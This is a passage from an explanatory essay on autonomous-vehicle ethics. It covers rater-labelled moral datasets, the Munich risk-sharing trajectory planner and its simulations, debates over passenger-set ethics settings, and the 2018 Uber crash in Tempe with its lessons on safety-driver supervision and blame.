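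Mbrice and colleagues treat the raters' departures from the utilitarian answers as bias. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, take the opposite approach. They collected 33,577 two-second clips, mostly from moments when human drivers had scored badly on a standard set of driving rules, and had annotators judge whether the driving was reasonable in context. The annotators approved about 85% of the clips. When they approved a clip despite a broken rule, the researchers treated the rule as irrelevant to that scene and trained a model to ignore it in similar ones. The model ranked a reasonable clip above an unreasonable one about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the rule-based score.

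Each group decided in advance which side would be wrong. Trusting the person's judgment is easier to defend for lane-keeping than for casualties. Lane markings exist to keep people safe and traffic moving, and a person watching a car edge round a parked van can see that staying in the lane would serve neither purpose. Casualties matter in themselves, so a rater who prefers more of them needs a stronger reason than one who prefers leaving the lane.

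In the Stony Brook codebook, staying on course is correct in all 200 scenarios under the duty-based theory but in only 60 under the utilitarian one. A rater who always chose to stay on course could therefore score 100% or 30%, depending on which theory the researchers used to mark the answers.

The duty-based column is a rough version of Kant's ethics, which forbids using a person merely as a means. A car that swerves away from three people and hits a fourth has not used the fourth, because the swerve would still have saved the three if nobody had been in the other path. Always staying on course is closer to a rule against redirecting harm, which some duty-based thinkers accept and others reject.

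Ethical theories often conflict. To build their test, Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 ambiguous scenarios from five ethical perspectives. In 218 of them, at least two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. These are a language model's versions of the theories, but the conflicts still make it hard to treat any one theory as the source of correct answers.

Some disagreements are mistakes, made because a rater is tired, misreads a scene or lacks information. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people rated occasions when a car's emergency braking had activated, and all three agreed in just over two-thirds of cases. They probably disagreed on the rest partly because they saw only a replay from above, with boxes for vehicles and no camera view.

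Checking answers for consistency is a way to look for mistakes without assuming an ethical theory. If someone stays silent in both versions of the deer example, then wants to change an answer after seeing the two side by side, one of the answers was wrong by that person's own standards. But someone else may stand by both answers because they believe causing harm is worse than allowing it, and the paired test counts that as bias too.

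Whether it is a mistake to treat acting and not acting differently depends on the case. Lee and colleagues give the example of advising that an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled, but advising against arranging the same operation for a patient in the same condition. Almost anyone would call that a mistake, because in both cases the patient who bears the risks also gets the benefits. A car that swerves into someone who was previously safe is closer to the trolley problem, where there is at least a reason to treat acting and not acting differently.

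It is also unclear whose judgement should count. Mbrice and colleagues wanted ordinary moral intuition, so they excluded anyone with formal training in the two theories. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, relied on expertise instead. One of them, who has a doctorate in Chinese philosophy, reviewed 135 driving cases annotated with Confucian principles such as benevolence and moderation. A language model then consulted these cases while driving on a simulated motorway. It finished 72% to 93% of its drives without a collision, depending on the traffic, and beat the best rival method in each traffic condition. Avoiding collisions is not evidence of benevolence, so this result doesn't show that the expert's values were the right ones.

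Raters are of little use if a developer has already decided that a car should minimise casualties, since direct training on a designed reward came much closer to that goal. Developers need raters if they want the car to reflect people's views, but they should not then grade the policy against a theory those people may reject. They should instead report how often the policy makes the same choice as raters in scenarios it has not seen, which Mbrice and colleagues do not do.

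## The Munich trajectory planner: sharing out risk, and who sets the weights

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) wrote ethical principles as formulas, which their software applies to every manoeuvre, whether or not a crash is close. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes this planner, which compares paths by the risk each would impose on each person. Anyone can inspect its principles, whereas nobody could tell what principle the Stony Brook policy had learned from two people's choices. But someone must decide how much each principle counts before the planner can run.

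### How the planner measures risk

Ten times a second, the planner generates many possible paths for the next two seconds and calculates the risk each path poses to every road user. It can share out risk only among people the perception software has found, so the penalties chosen at that earlier stage still matter.

Li and Okhrin took their harm formula and their definition of risk, collision probability times harm, from this planner. A neural network predicts where each road user will go, and the planner calculates how likely the car is to hit them. Harm runs from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible injury. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the formula to American crash records. It estimates the chance of a serious injury from the speeds, masses, angle and point of impact, with one version for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

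A person's risk on a path is the highest risk they face at any instant. Suppose that at the most dangerous moment of overtaking a cyclist, there is a 5% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.6 to the cyclist. The cyclist's risk on that path is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030.

The harm formula already contains moral choices. Geisslinger and colleagues left out age, gender and damage to property, and chose not to rank death as worse than a lifelong disability. Treating the two alike is also a moral judgement, and participants in the Dutch preference study did not share it.

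### Five principles

The Bayes principle is utilitarian and favours the path with the lowest total risk. The equality principle favours the path on which people's risks differ least. The maximin principle, which Geisslinger and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls, protects the worst-off by minimising the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely that harm is. The planner combines all three:

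risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average difference between two people's risks + w₃ × (greatest harm)^γ

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each principle counts. The last term ignores probability, so it would usually be far larger than the others. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks it.

The responsibility principle discounts the risk to people who helped create the danger. The risk to a pedestrian who runs into the road against the rules would count for somewhat less, as would the risk to a driver who follows too closely. Every motor vehicle also receives a small discount that grows with its mass, because heavier vehicles bring more danger to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

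The discount is meant to stay below 100%, so that the planner never gains by putting a responsible person in more danger. The formula as printed does not guarantee this. It divides the total risk by the number of road users but leaves the discount undivided, so with ten people on the street, any discount above 10% would reward the planner for raising the responsible person's risk. This looks like a slip in the notation, but if a car's code contained the same slip, a rule meant to be fair would give the planner a reason to endanger someone.

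The fifth principle is a ceiling on acceptable risk. The planner may choose a path above the ceiling only if every alternative is also unacceptable. The ceiling cannot be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. For paths below the ceiling, the planner adds costs for delay and discomfort to the risk cost. When no acceptable path remains, it drops those costs and compares paths by risk alone.

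### Two ways past a cyclist

Suppose the car has two ways past a cyclist. Path A runs close to the bicycle, and path B swings out towards oncoming traffic.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| Passenger's risk | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| Total | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| Difference | 0.028 | 0 |

The planner would choose A if it minimised total risk, and B if it either protected the person at highest risk or equalised the risks. If it used only the total and equality principles, it would choose A only when total risk had more than 93% of the weight, because A reduces total risk slightly but distributes it very unequally.

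The example simplifies the worst-off principle by comparing risks, whereas the Munich formula compares harms. Suppose that hitting the cyclist would cause a harm of 0.6 on either path, and that the passenger's risk of 0.018 on path B comes from a 2% chance of a head-on crash with a truck, which would cause a harm of 0.9. The greatest possible harm is then 0.6 on path A and 0.9 on path B, so the Munich formula selects path A, even though the cyclist's risk there is fifteen times the passenger's. A rule meant to protect the worst-off can therefore favour the person who is already safer, because it depends only on the severity of the worst possible crash.

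In practice, the ceiling might rule out both paths. The highest ceiling tested in later simulations was 0.001, far below the cyclist's risk on either path. If the car could stay behind the bicycle without exceeding the ceiling, it would have to do so.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through 2,000 simulated traffic scenes. The standard planner ignored risk, the selfish one minimised the risk to its own car, and the ethical one gave equal weights to total risk, equality and the worst-off. Pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risk with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the risk to the planner's own car was similar in both cases.

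*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation (Geisslinger, 2024), repeats the test with weights from a survey and gives the harm from all the simulated crashes. The table separates people in other vehicles from pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. The last three planners each applied a single principle.

| Planner | Own car | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total |
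|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Ethical mix | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner caused 46% less harm than the standard one, because avoiding a crash to protect the car's occupants also protects whoever the car would have hit. The ethical mix caused only 2% less total harm than the selfish planner, but it changed who was harmed. Harm to vulnerable road users fell by 56%, harm to the car's own occupants rose by 6%, and harm to people in other vehicles rose by about a third. By these figures, people in other vehicles took on about twice as much of the extra harm as the car's own occupants, although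 Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car.

Some of the principles had unexpected results when used alone. The equality principle led to the least harm for vulnerable road users, but total harm was 36% higher than when the planner minimised total risk. A planner can make risks more equal by endangering people who were safe, which philosophers call levelling down. The worst-off principle did almost as badly as ignoring risk, and vulnerable road users suffered more than three times as much harm as under the total-risk planner. A planner that tries to avoid the worst possible crash, regardless of its probability, may accept a more likely crash that is only slightly less severe.

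The planner that minimised total risk led to less harm overall than the ethical mix and did nearly as well for vulnerable road users, because the harm formula already accounts for a collision hurting a cyclist more than a driver. On these results, the case for adding the other two principles is weak, although the differences are small and Geisslinger gives no margins of error.

Many of the scenes were deliberately difficult, so the totals are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. Because other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, Geisslinger and colleagues could not test the responsibility principle.

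The fixed traffic also affected the test of the ceiling. With the ethical mix, a ceiling of one in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a stricter ceiling of one in a million raised it again to 12.73. Geisslinger suggests that a car that slows or stops in such a simulation may get hit by vehicles that would have braked in real life. In a separate demonstration on a country road with oncoming trucks, the planner overtook a slow scooter when it had no ceiling and stayed behind when it had one.

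### Later tests

Li and Okhrin trained their simulated car, which learned to stay behind a cyclist, with an objective that combines the same total-risk, equality and worst-off principles. A trained policy may suit complicated traffic better than comparing paths by formula, but the weights on the principles then affect the car's behaviour only through a neural network. An inspector can still read those weights in the training code, but can no longer trace a particular manoeuvre to a principle.

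Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the automated car's point of view. They argue that two road users can face different risks in the same encounter, because one would suffer more in a crash or has less idea of what the other is about to do. The planner accounts for the difference in harm by calculating a separate figure for each person, but it leaves out what other people know about the car. For example, a driver with an automated car in their blind spot cannot foresee that it will cut in, even if the car's sensors show plenty of room.

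Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that accounts for how predictable the car's movements are to others, which they describe as a form of self-reflection. They tested it in 683 simulated scenes. A planner that gave equal weight to the car's view and other road users' views raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with one that used only the car's view. A purely altruistic planner, which used only the others' views, had the highest overall risk because it exposed the car to so much danger.

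In one scene, the car had to merge into a line of traffic. It accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed down to take a larger gap further back when they could not. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of what other people know about a car are still rudimentary. Four-fifths of the scenes were variations on a single type of junction, and again the other vehicles did not react.

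None of these tests used a real car. TUM (2023) announced that it would test the software on the street with its research vehicle EDGAR, and Geisslinger's dissertation still lists this as the next step. The prototype was also too slow for live driving. On an ordinary laptop processor, it took about 107 milliseconds to predict the movements of five road users and work out which of those movements would be legal, more than the 100 milliseconds it had for the whole plan. Calculating the risks took nearly all the extra time the ethical planner needed, and applying the principles to them took about 0.1% of it.

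### When the estimates are wrong

The choice of path also depends on the accuracy of those risk estimates. In the example with the cyclist, minimising total risk leads to path A, which has a total of 0.032 against 0.036 for path B. If the harm formula understates injuries to cyclists, and the cyclist's true risk on each path is 50% higher than estimated, the totals become 0.047 for path A and 0.045 for path B, so the same principle leads to path B. An engineer who fitted the harm formula to different crash records could therefore reverse the choice without changing any of the ethical weights.

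The probabilities are also uncertain. The Munich planner allows for errors in predicting where people will go, but not for errors in detecting them or in locating the car. Geisslinger also notes that the bell-shaped predictions extend beyond the edge of the road to places where a vehicle cannot go. This leaves too little probability on the road, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision. In the scooter demonstration the ceiling was one in ten million, so even a small error may decide whether the car overtakes.

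*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) presents a method that estimates collision probability and severity together, distinguishes between types of collision, and runs fast enough for live planning. Engineers can also substitute more accurate injury models. The method's speed removes one reason to use crude estimates, but the planner would still treat reliable and unreliable estimates alike unless it also received a margin of error.

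### Weights from a survey

Geisslinger and colleagues wanted a social consensus on the weights and did not claim to know the right ones. Geisslinger's dissertation reports a first attempt to find that consensus. In an online survey, each participant saw nine pairs of options for sharing risk between two people and chose from each pair as an outside observer. In one question, the first option gave one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the other safe. The second gave one person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm. The total risk was the same in both options, so the choice showed whether the participant cared more about equality, which favours the second, or about avoiding the worst injury, which favours the first.

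Geisslinger excluded participants who answered any question in under two seconds, leaving 247 of 273. The average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality. For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights fit all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. The three principles therefore capture much of how these people judged. But participants differed widely, and Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus, since nobody asked whether people could accept it. Most participants were German men in their twenties, whom Geisslinger reached through LinkedIn and a journal article.

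The weights may not suit real driving either. The sample question used probabilities between 20% and 80%, and at those levels worrying about the worst injury is reasonable. On the road, the probabilities are often tiny, and a principle that ignores them can do far more damage, as the simulation of the worst-off principle showed. Participants who gave that principle a third of the weight had not seen this result.

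Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied to the Munich researchers in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The weights exist to settle such conflicts, so the conflict itself is not a defect. The objection about context is more serious, because Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and a rule for designing those does not obviously apply to a car's position in its lane.

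Kirchmair and Paulo later wrote a book on the subject. According to Hölzer's (2025) review article in *Enter Technico*, they argue that the public has to decide whom automated cars save. Others could make that decision instead.

### A knob for the passenger

The Munich researchers published their code as TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. Anyone who runs the comparison can choose the weights by typing "ethical", "ego" or "standard". A carmaker could offer its customers the same choice.

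Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose something similar in *The Ethical Knob*. Before a trip, the passenger would turn a dial that runs from altruistic, which favours other people, through impartial to egoistic, which favours those in the car. If a crash were unavoidable, the software would apply that setting. The manufacturer would have to provide the dial and make sure the car followed it.

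Their argument is partly legal. Many legal systems excuse a driver who, in immediate danger, saves their own life by sacrificing someone else's. A programmer who writes the same preference into a car years earlier is in no danger and may have no such excuse. The knob lets the person whose life is at stake make the decision instead of the programmer.

The Munich formula could include such a knob as a weight k on the passenger's risk, with a weight of 1 − k on the cyclist's. Path B then scores 0.018 at every setting. On the impartial setting (k = 0.5), path A scores 0.016, so the car takes A. It also takes A on the egoistic setting, and changes to B only when k falls below about 0.43. A passenger who turned the knob from egoistic to impartial would therefore not reduce this cyclist's risk.

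A knob also doesn't settle how to divide risk among the people outside the car, and it doesn't suit every vehicle, since four strangers sharing a driverless taxi might want four different settings. The strongest objection is that the cyclist, who may bear most of the risk, has no control over the setting.

### One setting for everyone

Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars*, argue that letting people choose their own car's ethics setting would leave everyone worse off. Suppose two drivers each pick a setting. If both pick the impartial setting, each has a risk of 3. If only one picks the selfish setting, that driver's risk falls to 2 and the other's rises to 5. If both pick the selfish setting, each has a risk of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each driver is safer with the selfish setting whatever the other does, so both choose it and end up with a risk of 4 instead of 3.

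An altruistic driver has the same problem, since an unselfish setting leaves them exposed to everyone else's selfish settings. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require all cars to minimise overall harm, because this serves each person's own interests. On their argument, people can accept this rule without being generous, provided everyone else must follow it too.

This works only if selfish settings harm other people more than they benefit those who choose them. The Munich simulations give some support for that, although the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical mix increased harm to the car's occupants by 0.51 and reduced harm to everyone else by 0.84.

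The argument from mutual advantage is weaker when people's positions differ. Someone who both drives and walks gains from the rule as a pedestrian what they give up as a driver. A person who only travels in a large car may lose by it, while a child who walks to school gains without giving anything up. Fairness to that child is a good reason to make the setting mandatory, but it is a different reason from mutual advantage.

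### What people approve and what they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) measured this conflict in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which reports six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But only 23% supported sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

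People were less keen to own such a car. Participants in another survey imagined riding with a family member and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. Participants still thought the second car was more moral, so they were mostly happy for other people to buy it.

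This seems to be a reason to make the setting mandatory, but participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 if the government required the car to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that if automated cars are safer than human drivers, a rule that puts buyers off could cause more deaths than it prevents.

The surveys probably overstate the problem for a planner like the Munich one. Participants imagined a car that would certainly kill them and a relative, whereas the ethical mix raised the harm to the car's occupants by 6% in scenes that were often deliberately dangerous. Participants also said what they would buy before they had any experience of such cars. Taxi passengers don't buy the car and may never ask about its settings.

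### Dividing the choice

One possible compromise would divide the choice among the state, the manufacturer and the buyer. The state would set the ceiling on risk, much as it already sets speed limits, and would forbid some grounds for choosing between people. Manufacturers would pick weights within those limits and publish them. Buyers would choose among the approved settings, or among manufacturers. Geisslinger's dissertation suggests that different companies might come to offer different ethical settings.

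The simulations support this division of work. The best ceiling cut total harm by about a fifth and left its distribution much the same, while the weights mainly changed who suffered it. A government could therefore limit the overall danger without settling every dispute about fairness. But a wide approved range would bring back Gogoll and Müller's dilemma, since each buyer would have a reason to choose the most selfish setting allowed and each manufacturer a reason to offer it.

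The state would also have to check that the cars complied. Geisslinger suggests either requiring companies to disclose their methods or testing cars in selected scenes. Disclosure works only if people can interpret the software. An inspector could not just watch a car drive, because in most scenes the selfish and ethical planners took almost the same path. But in a few, the paths chosen under two principles were more than ten metres apart after two seconds, and those scenes would make good tests.

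### Driving without ethics

All these proposals treat the car's behaviour as someone's ethical choice, but they leave open whether the car itself makes one. Poszler (2024), one of the Munich planner's developers, writes in the dissertation *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* that companies create "artificial moral agents" when they program such principles. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) reject this idea in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, arguing that a machine cannot make an ethical decision, although its actions can have ethical effects. They reason that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding what they refer to, and that nobody can reduce values such as dignity to a calculation.

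They illustrate this with an imaginary coffee machine that decides whom to serve. If it gives coffee to young men and never to old women, it discriminates, even though it has no concept of age or sex. Its designers have to limit what it can do to people rather than try to give it a conscience, which would be pointless.

Evans and colleagues would have human experts list the morally relevant facts about the places where the car will drive, instead of trying to reproduce moral reasoning in software. Every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger if a collision would hurt them more. People then give each claim an additional weight, called a valence, to reflect what society finds acceptable, and write a profile that settles conflicts between claims. One profile protects whoever has the highest valence, as long as the passenger does not risk severe injury. People would review the profiles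 and valences as laws and public expectations changed.

Evans and colleagues propose a formula in which the valence multiplies the penalty for getting close to a person, so in ordinary traffic as well as in a crash, the car would leave more room for someone with a stronger claim. This closely resembles the Munich planner, which also multiplies people's risks by numbers that humans chose. A reader can doubt Evans and colleagues' account of what machines understand and still accept their design advice, since the Munich weights came from a survey, not the software.

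The advice matters most when something goes wrong. On this view, if a car passes a cyclist too closely, the company must be able to name the person or body that approved the profile, and cannot simply say that the car decided. Naming an approver does not guarantee a good profile. Evans and colleagues allow valences to vary with age or gender if the public finds that acceptable, but the Munich planner rules this out and German law restricts it.

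## The Tempe crash of 2018: a human supervisor behind the wheel

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to take over if it failed. Engineers, managers and state officials had all made decisions that contributed to the crash, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

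The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's sensors and software. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit. The road was dry and the street lights were on.

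| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software changes the class to "other" and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 | It changes the class back to vehicle |
| 3.9 | It predicts that this "vehicle" will continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The class alternates between vehicle and "other" |
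| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It changes the class to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It changes the class to bicycle, fully in the car's path. Steering round is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
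| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to turn the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed by about 5 mph, but mainly because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

### A new object at every change of label

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but its switching between classes did more damage than any single wrong label. Each time the class changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been and treated it as new. It predicted that a new object would stay still, and ignored it unless it was in the car's path. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted the usual behaviour for that class, such as a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane continuing along that lane. Herzberg's successive positions showed something crossing the road, whatever its class, but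 the software did not combine them.

Uber's engineers had not programmed the software to expect people to cross the road outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from someone's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to look out for people crossing outside crosswalks, and drivers told investigators they routinely encountered such people. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

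After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to account for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash with a September 2018 version of the software, the car recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash whose details it already knew, but the result suggests that a fix was feasible.

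The changing labels were also a sign that the software could not interpret the scene. A system with some self-recognition, such as SAGE's running estimate of its own uncertainty, could have responded by slowing down or alerting the driver, but Uber's software did neither.

### The one-second delay

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a crash would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or applying the brakes more abruptly than a set limit allowed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not signal that the delay had begun. If the danger remained, the software braked only if it could still prevent the crash within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though harder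 braking would have made the impact less severe.

Uber introduced the delay because of false alarms, which involve the same trade-off as deciding how heavily to penalize different perception errors. The delay reduced needless braking but increased the risk to anyone who really was in front of the car, and the engineers relied on the safety driver to protect that person. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe.

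The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking. Uber had these switch off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, varying how Herzberg walked in 20 ways. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

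Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency, kept Volvo's system on and removed the delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, although its cars were limited to 25 mph instead of 45.

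### What the driver could have done

Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

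Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the software's status, but its records show no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said that she was instead looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). If that is true, she was at least partly distracted by work, but she still wasn't watching the road.

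According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The two-second figure counts from when the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers on a curve don't usually look beyond their own lanes. Investigators seem to have subtracted the full two seconds or so that the car needed to stop. This is cautious, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time. On the board's braking figures, the car could stop in about 21 metres, so a driver could have begun full braking as late as 1.1 seconds before impact. That would give the driver about 2.8 seconds from the start of the straight.

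Vasquez took about a second to react after looking up. With that reaction time, she would have had to look up a little over two seconds before impact to stop in time.

### How Uber supervised its supervisors

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars, and provided a tablet to simplify note-taking. The driver occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or object to the driver using a phone.

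Uber told drivers to keep a foot over the brake and their hands just above the wheel, and it banned phone use. A camera filmed the driver, but managers seldom checked the recordings for compliance, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. The real number of violators was probably higher, since managers checked so rarely. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

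Uber's test division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the company had dropped the second person because everything was going so well. He blamed this on automation complacency, a term people usually apply to operators.

### Why watching is hard

Automation complacency means paying too little attention to an automated system, typically because it rarely fails. The NTSB cites evidence of it from a 1993 experiment on monitoring several simulated industrial systems, a 2001 study of air traffic control, and investigations of aircraft and ship accidents. The research it reviews also found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving the software can make its supervisor less reliable.

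Suppose the software needs a human to intervene once every 10,000 miles. A driver who looks away a third of the time would miss one of these moments about every 30,000 miles. Vasquez's route was 11.2 miles long, so that is about one miss in 2,700 laps, and after nearly every lap, looking away would seem harmless. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

Taking over is also difficult. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examines the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who misread the situation and kept raising the nose when they needed to lower it. They had four minutes and twenty seconds before the aircraft hit the sea. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness tends to fall as automation increases, and that their skills decline when they don't use them. A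 driver has a simpler task than a pilot but far less time to respond.

The records from Tempe contain two response times for Vasquez. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was handing back control, and she took the controls three seconds later. In the crash, she moved the wheel about one second after looking up. These two responses give a rough idea of which warnings could have helped, although they come from one person rather than a controlled test, and the earlier alert was not urgent.

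| Warning | Seconds before impact | Enough for a 1-second response? | Enough for a 3-second response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at first detection (hypothetical) | 5.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Volvo's collision warning (switched off) | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| Uber's alarm | 0.2 | No | No |

The table assumes that the driver brakes fully, which had to start no later than about 1.1 seconds before impact. An alarm at first detection would have given the driver the most time, but Herzberg was then two lanes away and the software could not reliably classify her. If it sounded an alarm for every such object, drivers would soon learn to ignore it.

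### What driver monitoring can repair

After the crash, Uber installed cameras that detect when a driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor, who checks the video. Uber also brought back the second person and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two.

Whether a chime would have prevented this crash depends on how many seconds "several" means. Vasquez looked down six seconds before impact. If the chime had sounded after three seconds and she had reacted in one, she would have had two seconds left, enough to stop. If it had sounded after four, she would have had one second left, slightly too little to stop but enough to slow the car considerably. The reports to her supervisor could have mattered more, because she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road about 23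 minutes earlier, and an attentive supervisor could have ended the drive then.

A camera can show where a driver is looking but not whether they understand what they see. A driver who looks ahead while thinking about something else may pass the camera's check and still react late. Monitoring also cannot give an attentive driver more time to react, or tell them that the software has misidentified an object they can see. The NTSB said that Uber's changes only begin to address the problem.

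### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days. As Fortune (2018) noted, this avoided a civil case that might have set a precedent on liability for automated vehicles.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another Arizona county to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part but did not explain why. Polk sent the case back for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

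Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to Newsday, she pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a failure to deal with their complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's lax oversight of testing as a factor. The state had not required Uber to apply for permission or submit a safety plan.

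The last contributing factor was Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away. Signs prohibited crossing where she did, but the city had laid bricks on the central reservation in a pattern that looked like a footpath. It later replaced them with rocks.

This list explains why the crash happened, but the NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil damages cases. The board can name a driver as the probable cause of a crash even when the driver deserves only part of the blame.

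### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, despite having only limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

Elish's clearest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, but they needed to know the water level and the control room had no direct display of it. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish does not think every failure follows this pattern. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the operators had no way to see the fault, and the manufacturer was blamed.

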